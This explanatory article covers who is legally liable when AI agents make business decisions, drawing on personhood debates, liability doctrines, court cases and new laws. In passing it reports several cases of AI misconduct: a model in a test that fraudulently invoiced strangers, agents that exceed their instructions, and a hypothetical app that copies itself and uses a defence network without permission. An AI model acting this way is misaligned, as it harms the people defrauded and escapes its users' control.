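# Who is accountable when an AI makes business decisions: liability, legal personhood and human owners

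## What it means to answer for a business decision

Accountability for AI business decisions concerns who must answer when an AI system makes a choice for a company and the choice does harm. AI systems already set prices, hire shop staff and, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), negotiate contracts with suppliers. Systems that carry out tasks such as buying, selling or signing by themselves are called AI agents. Under present law, an AI agent cannot own anything and nobody can sue or fine it, so a person or company has to answer in its place. Lawyers, legislators and AI researchers disagree about which person or company, and about whether the law should change.

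"Answering" for a decision can mean paying for the harm, as when a company compensates people its food made ill. It can mean being punished with a fine, a prison sentence or dismissal. It can also mean explaining the decision to a board, a regulator or a judge. Different people often bear these burdens. If a delivery driver runs a red light and injures a cyclist, the employer or its insurer pays, the driver is fined and perhaps dismissed, and a depot manager may have to tell an inspector why the schedule was so tight.

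When an AI agent makes the decision, payment is easier to arrange than punishment or explanation, since an insurer can cover harm done by software much as it covers harm done by drivers. Punishment is the hardest to apply. A company can switch an AI agent off, but nobody knows whether the prospect deters the agent at all, as fear of dismissal deters a manager. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from AI, raises the same doubt about fines and imprisonment. Explanation is somewhere in between. An AI agent will give reasons on request, but they may not be what drove the choice, and a regulator will want a human to vouch for them. A scheme that compensates victims may therefore still leave nobody who can be dismissed or questioned.

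### Legal persons

A legal person is anyone or anything the law allows to hold rights and duties, own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Every human being is a legal person, which lawyers call a natural person. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, uses the usual term, juridical persons, for non-human entities to which a legal system has granted certain rights and duties. Companies are by far the most common, but the category also includes temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the whole ecosystem of Ecuador, so the concept is not limited to groups of people.

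The word "person" comes from the Latin *persona*, the mask an actor wore. *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, traces how the word moved from the theatre into Roman law, where it came to mean the legal roles a human could hold, such as owner, debtor, creditor, plaintiff or defendant. The paper describes two modern views of legal personhood. On the singularist view, an entity is a legal person if it can hold even one right or duty, so animals protected by cruelty laws would count. On the cluster view, personhood is a large bundle of legal roles, with the adult human as the standard case and other persons holding some of them. Children, for example, need a guardian to make contracts for them, and a company can make contracts and sue but cannot marry.

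The cluster view is more useful for business decisions because paying for harm requires several legal powers at once. The payer must be able to owe a debt and appear in court when the creditor sues, and must own something to pay with. Brakel calls this narrow commercial bundle "thin" personhood, in contrast to the "thick" personhood of human citizens, which includes the vote and free speech. The two overlap somewhat, because American courts give companies a good deal of free-speech protection. Most of the argument about AI in business is about thin personhood.

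Companies acquired a separate legal personality for practical reasons. Chesterman traces it to medieval guilds and church institutions, where it let the body outlive its members and limited their risk. Brakel's first modern example is the Dutch East India Company of 1602, which could own property, make contracts and go to court as a single entity rather than as a group of investors. A merchant owed money for rope could sue the company instead of tracking down everyone who had funded a voyage, and the debt survived even if half of them had died or sold their shares.

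Theorists still disagree about what a company is, and their disagreement bears on whether an AI system could be a legal person. Chesterman describes three theories. Under the aggregate theory, a company is shorthand for humans who have agreed to act together; under the concession theory, it is whatever the state chose to create; and under the realist theory, it has interests and an identity of its own. If the aggregate theory is right, an AI system is a poor candidate for legal personhood because it isn't shorthand for a group of people. The concession theory poses no such barrier, since a legislature that can make a river a legal person can do the same for a computer program.

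Whatever the theory, a company acts only through its members and employees, and the law counts certain of their acts as the company's. Chesterman relies on this when he rejects the comparison between companies and AI. He argues that a company's decisions trace back to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system may act in ways that even its makers cannot explain. Brakel goes further, claiming that every corporate decision traces back to an identifiable human director. That oversimplifies how large companies work, since a dangerous product can result from dozens of small choices that no director saw. Still, every ordinary company has people in named offices, and they have duties whether or not they made the particular decision.

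### Why an AI cannot own or owe

An AI system has none of the powers in the bundle, because it is not a human being and no legislature has made it a juridical person. People can create a company by filing papers under a companies statute, but there is no equivalent filing for an AI model.

An AI system therefore cannot hold title, or legal ownership, even to property it controls. An AI agent may have the password to a bank account or the key to a cryptocurrency wallet and be able to move the money, but the money still belongs to whichever person or company has title to it. Likewise, if an AI agent buys a van for a bakery, the bakery owns the van.

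Courts enforce their judgments against property, for example by freezing an account, diverting part of a wage or ordering the sale of a building. An AI system has no property or wages of its own for a court to take. The servers it runs on usually belong to a cloud company, and the rights in the model belong to its developer.

A claimant suing an AI would not reach enforcement, because a lawsuit needs a defendant that the court recognises. A 2024 case against Air Canada came close to testing this point. The airline's website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and held the airline liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case on the responsibility of firms that use automated agents.

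A legislature could remove some of these obstacles more easily than others. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could already grant an AI legal personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should. Such a law would create a defendant without giving it any money to pay damages. He points out that if a self-driving car were a legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect from the car, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

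Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood, the earliest in 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Newer bills are more specific about business. Ohio's pending House Bill 469 would stop AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. A Missouri bill would do the same and also bar AI from holding title to any property, including digital assets, as Didonna (2026) reported in March in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*. Even in places without such a ban, an AI system has no legal personality unless a law grants it.

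Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, two companies' programs can form a binding contract between those companies even if no human looked at the terms. Chesterman notes that this law and others like it make the contract valid without treating the machine as a person. He compares the machine to a pen: if it slips, the mistake binds the writer. On this approach, if an AI agent orders 40 tonnes of flour instead of four, its user has bought 40 tonnes, subject to whatever rules on mistake would help a human buyer.

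The pen comparison helps in deciding whether a deal exists, but it helps less when several companies' AI agents deal with one another and something later goes wrong. Blycha and colleagues observe that current technical standards can show that an AI agent exists and had permission to enter a given system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the authority it used. A court can work that out afterwards from contracts and logs, but the process is slow.

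### Who does what in a company

When an AI agent acts for a company, the company is normally the party to the contract and the defendant in the lawsuit. This doesn't settle who inside the company is responsible for what.

Shareholders put in the money and elect the board. They are the residual claimants: they keep whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else, so they gain or lose depending on how well it is run. The board of directors sets policy, approves the largest decisions, and appoints and dismisses the chief executive. In many countries its members must be natural persons. The chief executive and the other officers run the business from day to day, and staff carry out the work. Each level gives authority to the one below and receives explanations from it, and somebody at each level can remove the people below. In a small firm one human may fill every role. Many small American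 firms are limited liability companies, or LLCs, whose owners are called members.

Directors cannot fulfil their duties by staying ignorant. Drawing on Australian, British and Delaware law, Blycha and colleagues describe a duty to take reasonable steps to learn about the company's affairs and to maintain systems that bring serious risks to the board's attention. They apply this duty to AI agents that employees have started using without permission, and conclude that directors ought to have known about the harm these agents cause.

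Payment, unlike punishment and explanation, stops at the company's own assets. Under limited liability, the owners of a company can lose what they invested but normally do not owe its debts. Someone who puts $50,000 into a company that ends up owing $5 million loses the $50,000 and keeps their house. This rule lets people invest in businesses they have no time to supervise, and a great deal of modern commerce depends on it. But when a company's debts exceed its assets, the people it owes absorb the difference. A bank can charge interest in advance to cover that risk, while a customer who gets food poisoning has no similar way to protect themselves.

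Courts sometimes set the rule aside and make the owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil. Chesterman says the usual grounds are fraud or injustice. An interviewee in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* said that before holding a parent company liable, a court would consider factors including whether the owners had kept up the corporate formalities and whether the conduct was within what the parent expected. Formalities such as separate bank accounts and proper records are evidence that the company was separate from its owner. Courts do not pierce the veil just because a company runs out of money.

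A legal agent is a person authorised to act for another, the principal, and whose acts can bind the principal. For example, a purchasing manager who signs an order for flour commits the company to buy it. The order can bind the company even if the manager had private instructions not to place it, provided the company's own conduct gave the supplier good reason to think the manager had authority. Legal agency mostly concerns contracts. The related doctrine for injuries is vicarious liability, which makes one party, such as an employer, liable for a wrong committed by another acting for it.

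A legal agent owes duties to the principal and can be made to pay for breaching them. Software can't owe duties or be made to pay, so an AI agent is not a legal agent. But the company that supplies the software is a legal person with money, and it may be a legal agent. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a claim go ahead that Workday, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, had acted as the legal agent of an employer that used them.

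### From advice to running the business

How far an AI system disturbs these arrangements depends on how much it decides. Some systems only advise. In January 2026 JPMorgan Asset Management, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, cut ties with the two main proxy advisers, which advise investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, called this the first such move by a major asset manager. The firm replaced the advisers with an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, which analyses data from the more than 3,000 meetings where the firm votes each year and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to TheCorporateCounsel.net's *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform* (2026). A manager who follows a bad recommendation has still made the choice, so clients know whom to ask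 about it.

Other systems decide under supervision. Nolla Health, a Utah company, announced in October 2026 that the state had authorised a pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve each prescription before it is issued. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus any case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. Physicians can therefore stop a mistaken prescription before it reaches the patient only in the first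 stage, and they will not review most prescriptions at all in the last.

In the most extreme cases, an AI agent runs the business. The startup Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 under an AI agent named Luna, which chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor and hired the staff. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the company's claim that its shops and cafés operate with no human decision-makers. But Andon Labs, which has human founders, is the formal employer of the two full-time workers Luna picked, and guarantees their pay. It also signed the three-year lease, according to the trade publication blooloop, and so owes the rent.

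At a café that Andon Labs runs in Stockholm, an AI agent called Mona set up contracts for electricity and internet and obtained permits for food handling, according to Daily Sabah. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, relays an Associated Press report that Mona bought too much bread on some days and missed the order on others. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In roughly its first month the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, though staff at Andon Labs attributed some of the spending to setup costs. They said Mona made the odd orders because it lost track of earlier purchases once these dropped out of its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time.

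Those losses fell on the firm that chose to run the experiment. Outsiders came closer to harm in a September test, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). The startup gave seven AI models $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and left them for 72 hours. None earned any revenue. After email providers blocked its mass mailings, one model, Qwen 3.8, switched to billing strangers, invoicing them more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs was able to void the invoices at once because it was watching. Its instruction had not told the model to bill only for real work.

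### The food company

An invented case makes it easier to compare the answers people have given. A food company has one human owner and $1 million in assets. It is an AI-run company, meaning that AI agents make its day-to-day decisions, whoever owns it. Here, a single agent makes them. A separate developer built the AI system, and the company is the deployer, the firm that puts the system to use. The agent switches to a cheaper supplier for an ingredient without asking a human for approval, and no human notices. The ingredient is contaminated, customers fall ill, and together they claim $10 million.

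Under current law, the contract with the new supplier binds the company even though no human saw it. The customers can sue the company but not the AI agent. They may well sue the supplier too, but the question here is who answers for choosing it. If they win in full against the company, its assets cover at most a tenth of what it owes them, and less once it has paid its lawyers and other creditors. The owner loses the business but does not have to pay the $9 million shortfall unless a court pierces the corporate veil. There is no purchasing manager to dismiss. If an inspector asks why the company changed suppliers, the owner can hand over the AI agent's logs and truthfully say they had not known about the change.

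The most conservative of the four main views is that the company and the people who direct it should answer for that switch as they would if an employee had made it. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new type of company for AI agents to run, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which identifiable humans would have to own. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promoted "non-human corporations" in a June 2026 newspaper article that Brakel criticises. His government's bill would allow AI agents or robots to run a company with or without human shareholders. The most radical view is that the AI itself could become the legal person, own property and owe the $10 million. The European Parliament raised this idea in 2017 when it asked for a study of "electronic persons".

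## The view that the company and its people answer for their AI

The main argument for keeping liability with companies is that a company that could pass its liability to a machine would have less reason to choose the machine carefully or monitor it. Chesterman notes that limited liability already causes similar problems in ordinary companies. He argues that if AI systems became legal persons, engineers and developers would gain similar protection, because they could build a system to act autonomously and then deny that they controlled it.

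He credits the example of the self-driving car that owns nothing to *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They concluded that the difficulty of holding "electronic persons" to account outweighed any moral interest that legal personhood might protect. In *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, Banteka (2021) cites them on the danger of a corporate shield and on the practical questions of who would represent an AI in court and whom a court could punish. She also studied American decisions since 1809 that granted legal personhood to artificial entities. She found that the judges' reasons varied more than scholars had assumed and do not support personhood for AI.

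In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan writes that for two thousand years non-human legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Her examples include the Roman *universitas*, an early corporate body, and the waqf, an Islamic charitable endowment. An AI agent, by contrast, acts without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human holds the responsible position. Neither making the AI a legal person nor leaving the law unchanged would put a human in that position, so anyone who holds the conservative view has to make sure that someone fills it.

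Chesterman's proposals go some way towards this. He wants the law to make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security for potential harms. He would even accept special corporate structures for AI systems, provided any limit on liability was transparent and followed the rules that bind other companies. He would also reconsider his opposition to AI personhood if a machine demonstrably experienced the world and could answer for why it acted.

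### Judging conduct without finding intent

Some wrongs depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to apply when software made the decision. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two techniques that courts already use for humans. A court can ascribe an intention, as the law does when it treats someone who acts knowing that an injury is almost certain to follow as having intended it. Or a court can ignore the state of mind and compare the conduct with an external standard, as negligence law does with the "reasonable person".

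Under this approach, a court would presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. It would also expect the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care, or greater care where a human doing the same job would owe it. Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a human with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. A firm that manages clients' money as a fiduciary, bound to put their interests first, owes them the highest standard of care whether a person or a program picks the investments.

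In some cases the proposal would be harder on AI than on people. An American politician who sues a newspaper for defamation must prove that it knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth; carelessness is not enough. Under Ayres and Balkin's rule, the designer of a language model that invented the same story could be liable for carelessness alone. They argue that the lenient rule protects human liberty, since people who fear a lawsuit may keep quiet about things worth saying, and that a program has no liberty to protect. They are right about the program, but its designers may respond to the risk by making it refuse to discuss politicians at all. Ayres and Balkin consider the interests of readers and listeners, but think they don't justify a more lenient standard.

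Some defenders of this view assume that current AI agents lack human-like intentions. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which autonomous AI agents held on to goals and formed strategies, and they list factors for deciding when a court should treat such conduct as intentional. They would still not give AI legal personhood, because attributing an AI's conduct to people "does the practical work" that personhood is meant to do. The view therefore doesn't depend on settling whether AI agents have intentions.

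### What a victim must prove

A claim for breach of contract is the simplest route for anyone who dealt with the company directly. The claimant has to show that there was a contract, that the company broke it and that the breach caused a loss. The claimant does not usually have to prove carelessness, so nobody needs to explain what went on inside the AI. According to Ayres and Balkin, the company also cannot escape liability by claiming it did not know what its AI agent was doing.

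Contract claims against the company can be harder to bring if its AI agent exceeded its instructions. When a human purchasing manager does so, a supplier can often rely on the authority that the manager appeared to have. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, doubts that this rule extends to software, because there are few precedents for treating a non-person as an agent and a supplier may struggle to show that its reliance was reasonable. Terms of sale can also limit what a customer recovers, and people who have no contract with the company, such as a cyclist hit by its delivery robot, cannot bring a contract claim.

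The cyclist would more likely sue in negligence, and would have to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Petrin explains that AI strains these requirements because courts in Canada and Britain, when holding a company liable for fault, normally look for a human whose wrong they can attribute to the company. If no human did anything wrong, the claim fails. American courts have sometimes combined the acts and knowledge of several employees into a fault of the company itself. Petrin thinks this approach would suit AI better, since the court could ask whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard.

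Companies will also say that they could not have foreseen what the AI did. Blycha and colleagues reply that the law requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it would come about. AI agents are known to exceed their instructions sometimes, so their unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, likewise argues that a developer misallocates responsibility when it pleads that the chain of events was novel or obscure. This seems right for most business uses. For example, a company that lets software choose its suppliers can foresee that the software might choose a bad one, even if it cannot predict which.

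Vicarious liability would remove the need to prove the company's own fault, because it applies however carefully an employer hired and supervised. But the employee must have committed a wrong, and under present law only a human or a legal entity can be that wrongdoer. The law can treat a program as an instrument through which a company acts, though Petrin doubts how far this applies when the program's behaviour changes and is hard to foresee. If a court accepted the analogy with employees, the victim would still have to show that the AI agent fell below some standard of care while carrying out its assigned tasks. Ayres and Balkin would use the human standard, so an AI agent would fall short if it failed to ask a new supplier for safety records that a competent human buyer would have requested.

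Product liability applies to whoever made or sold a defective product. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design, and instructions or warnings. Ayres and Balkin think a harmful AI program is most like a product with a defective design, which courts judge by weighing the design's risks against its usefulness. Victims may struggle to show that there was a defect at all. A system that picks 10,000 sound suppliers and one disastrous one may be badly designed, or it may have made the sort of mistake that good buyers make. Telling these apart takes expert evidence about a system that its own developer may not fully understand. Petrin also notes that even under "strict" product liability, courts often consider foreseeability when deciding what counts as a defect.

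### What courts have decided

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, and it replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the same website ruled out claims made after travel, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the inaccurate information and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot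 had only given information, not done business on the airline's behalf.

*Mobley v. Workday* is a much larger case and concerns the company that supplied the AI. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none of them. The rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination, without naming any of the employers. American employment law applies to an employer and to "any agent" of an employer, so he argued that Workday was the employers' legal agent.

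Judge Rita Lin accepted that argument in July 2024, at the stage where a court asks only whether the allegations would be enough if true. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever their purpose. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. Its software was "participating in the decisionmaking process", she wrote, and did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote. By contrast, she reasoned, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be an employer's agent if the employer used it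 to sort workers by birthdate and remove everyone over forty.

Before the hearing, she asked whether anybody would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that rejected every graduate of a historically Black college. Her questions, quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, suggest she worried that perhaps nobody would be liable if vendors were exempt and the employers hadn't known.

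The case grew in May 2025, when the judge let the age claim go ahead on behalf of applicants nationwide, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On June 22, 2026 she ruled on claims under California's employment discrimination law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she held that Workday's liability would be direct, for its own part in the hiring decisions, and would not depend on whether its customers were liable. Discrimination may be harder to prove, because in May the court refused to order the disclosure of two key categories of evidence the plaintiffs wanted, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. Petrin warns that the agency ruling rests on the wording of anti-discrimination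 statutes and may not apply to other kinds of harm.

Developers have won at least one case by being careful. After ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host named Mark Walters was accused of fraud and embezzlement, Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had recognised the answer as false within about an hour and a half. Petrin reads the decision as basing liability on the warnings a developer gives and the care it takes to reduce errors, rather than holding it strictly liable just for releasing a system that it knows can make mistakes. In another case that year, a federal court in Florida was stricter about physical harm. It let parents sue over a chatbot that they blamed for their child's suicide, because releasing the product had created a foreseeable risk and therefore a duty to take precautions. The parties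 settled before trial.

Petrin observes that in all these cases the courts examined what an organisation had done, not whether the AI itself had acted wrongfully. This pattern supports the conservative view, although none of the cases involved an AI agent running a business.

### How developers and deployers share liability

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a court can divide blame between the developer of an automated system and its user. A Tesla with Autopilot switched on killed a woman in Florida while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a jury put a third of the fault on Tesla and two-thirds on the driver. A company that deploys an AI agent is in a similar position to the driver because it decides where to use the system and how closely to watch it. The developer, like Tesla, decides what the system can do and what warnings come with it.

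Business software often involves more than two parties. One firm may train a general model, another may adapt it, and a third may offer it as a service. Ayres and Balkin compare these firms to those that jointly make a finished product, and would base each firm's duty on its part in the work. The developer would have to choose training material with reasonable care, test for risks, build in safeguards and keep them up to date. A warning to users would not excuse a careless design. The deployer would have to use the system sensibly and check its output while the system remains prone to error.

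Chang divides responsibility according to who makes the decision. A vendor takes over part of the employer's job if its software rejects applicants before any human sees them, but not if it only supplies a searchable database. Software that only recommends falls in between. If recruiters almost never depart from its recommendations, Chang would treat the vendor as having decided. One difficulty is that a principal normally controls its legal agent, while an employer can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang answers that the employer keeps a right of control, even if it never exercises that right, because it can override a rejection, reconfigure the software or end the contract.

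Under this approach, a developer that only publishes its model for anyone to download is not the legal agent of a company that later runs it. The company has delegated nothing to the developer, so the company remains liable. This matters to victims because a small company may be less able to pay damages than a rich developer.

Contracts between the two firms can then shift the cost from one to the other. Workday negotiates indemnities, promises by one party to cover the other's losses, with its more than 10,000 business customers. Chang thinks these will handle most of the burden on the industry, and points out that staffing agencies have lived with liability as agents for decades. But an indemnity only settles which of the firms that signed it bears the loss. It doesn't reduce what an outsider can claim, and it is worth little if the firm that gave it has no money.

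Governments may also sue developers. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after alleged cyberattacks involving its AI agents and models. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

### New laws in California and Europe

California has closed off the defence that Air Canada tried. Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025) lists the law, AB 316, as in force since January 1, 2026. The law bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes the bill's author calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail".

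AB 316 only stops a company from defending itself by blaming the AI. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* keeps every other defence, including evidence that the harm was not foreseeable or that the defendant did not cause it, and lets a defendant show that someone else was at fault. A claimant still has to prove a case under one of the ordinary legal routes.

The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) notes that the directive covers software and AI systems. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports that a recital,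 part of the directive's explanatory preamble, treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells someone else's AI agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, and neither it nor the developer can use a contract term to escape a victim's claim.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. When deciding whether a product is defective, the court considers its ability to keep learning after sale. A developer therefore can't assume it will escape liability because the system changed after it was sold.

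Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain harms, such as injury, psychological damage and the destruction of personal data. It does not cover lost money. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear any resulting losses.

The AI Liability Directive, a separate EU proposal from 2022, would have made it easier to sue over AI under national fault-based liability rules. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on loosening the EU's AI Act, replied that the Act was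 already a full rulebook. But the Act mostly regulates how firms build and use AI, and it gives injured people no general right to compensation.

### State bans on AI personhood

The four state bans on AI personhood differ in wording and reach. *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes three of them. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and states that existing companies and municipalities keep theirs. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood for a similar list. In 2026 Tennessee changed its general legal definition of "person" to exclude AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine. North Dakota made a similar change in 2023.

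These laws change little in practice for now, and mainly guard against an unexpected decision by a court or agency. They also don't specify who should pay when an AI system does harm. Ohio's House Bill 469 would make the owner or user who directed the AI responsible, but it had stalled in committee by June 2026.

The bans also leave a loophole. Katherine Forrest, one of the podcast's hosts, points out that someone could set up a company that owns only an AI model and acts only through it. The company would be a legal person, and through it the AI might gain most of the practical benefits of personhood. The bans on AI officers and directors proposed in Ohio and Missouri come closer to preventing this than the four laws now in force.

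### The careful company

The main objection to the conservative view is that a company can do everything right and still be unable to foresee or prevent what its AI does. Suppose a company tests an AI agent for months, caps its spending and lets it buy only from certified suppliers, and the agent accepts a forged certificate that would have fooled an expert. The injured customers recover nothing under negligence law, because the company took reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues' point about foreseeability doesn't help here, because a company can foresee a kind of harm, take every reasonable precaution against it and still cause it.

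Petrin thinks such gaps are real but rare, because investigators can usually trace harm to some failure in design, testing, deployment or supervision. He identifies two gaps. One arises when a careful company's AI causes harm that nobody could have foreseen, and the other when an offence requires intent or knowledge that no human had.

The usual reply to the first is strict liability, which makes a company pay for certain harms however careful it was. The recitals of the EU directive (European Parliament, 2024) call liability without fault "the sole means" of fairly apportioning the risks of modern technology. Unlike the injured customer, the company chose to use the AI, profits from it, and can build the expected cost of accidents into its prices. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to consider whether to use the AI at all, a choice that Ayres and Balkin say the law should influence.

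Petrin doesn't think this justifies strict liability for every use of AI, though he would accept it for particular applications. A program that drafts emails poses very different risks from one that drives a lorry, and he cites earlier work doubting that broad strict liability for companies would achieve its aims of efficiency and fairness. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether deployers should be strictly liable, and worry that firms with no practical way to manage or insure the exposure would stop using AI agents. If the harm exceeds the benefit, though, stopping would be the right result. The worry is more convincing where firms can't yet estimate the harm, and so avoid uses that would have been worthwhile.

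Even the EU's rules don't fully close the gap. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer whose AI system failed in a new way would surely try this defence.

Strict liability does less to close Petrin's second gap. In the Bottleneck Labs test, an AI model sent strangers invoices for work it had never done. If a company's AI agent did the same without any human knowing, the strangers could probably get their money back, but a prosecutor who had to prove intent to defraud could not prove it against anyone. Ayres and Balkin would fill the gap by ascribing the intent or applying a standard of reasonable care. That may be acceptable when the penalty is a fine on the company, but it would be much harder to justify sending a human to prison on that basis.

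### The contaminated ingredient

The food company's customers can largely ignore the AI. Contaminated food is a defective product, and in Europe and most of the United States the company that made it is strictly liable for the illness it causes. The customers must show that the food was contaminated and that it made them ill, but not who chose the supplier or why. The objection about careful companies doesn't affect their claim, because the company would owe the same $10 million even if an experienced human buyer had made every possible check.

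Because the company has only $1 million, the customers will look for a second defendant, and the AI matters more in that claim. To win against the developer in the United States, they would probably have to prove negligence or a defective design. Much would depend on what the developer had sold. If it advertised the agent as able to vet food suppliers, and the agent compared only prices, the customers would have a good argument. If it sold a general-purpose agent with a clear warning against unsupervised purchasing, the company that ignored the warning would bear most of the fault. In the EU, the customers would not need to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove that the AI system was defective and that the defect led to their illness. In California, AB 316 would stop both firms from blaming the AI's autonomy, though each could blame the other or the supplier.

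The owner may also face criminal punishment. American food law allows a court to convict a responsible manager who had the power to prevent a violation, even if they didn't know about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rodent-infested warehouse, although he had delegated its sanitation to others. An owner who delegated purchasing to an AI agent and never checked the results would struggle to offer a better defense. Food law is unusual in this respect, so the owner of an advertising or software business would rarely face the same risk.

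None of this puts more money into the company. Unless the developer, the supplier or an insurer pays, the customers are still $9 million short, just as they would be if a human had chosen the supplier.

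## The view that AI-run companies need human owners

Holding a company liable for its AI agent works only if the victim can find out which company sent the agent. The food company's customers can, because its name is on the packet. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib describe a harder case. In 2030, a user taps "yes" when an AI app offers to speed up their home internet connection. The app makes 17 copies of itself, consults another firm's model and sends out many small models to test nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models shut down long ago, and nobody recognises the copy that approved the connection.

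One proposal is the A-corp, a company that AI agents run and identified humans own. Delaware has a draft bill for a similar form, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Under both schemes, every AI-run company has a human owner, who does not have to manage it. The owner puts in the money, appoints an AI manager and takes the profit.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want the law to identify AI agents in two senses. The first, "thin" identity, ties each act of an AI agent to a responsible human. Banks already do something similar when they check a new customer's identity, so that investigators can later connect a payment to a person. AI users have little reason to volunteer this information, because even a careful user would rather be hard to trace if something goes wrong. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a human identity.

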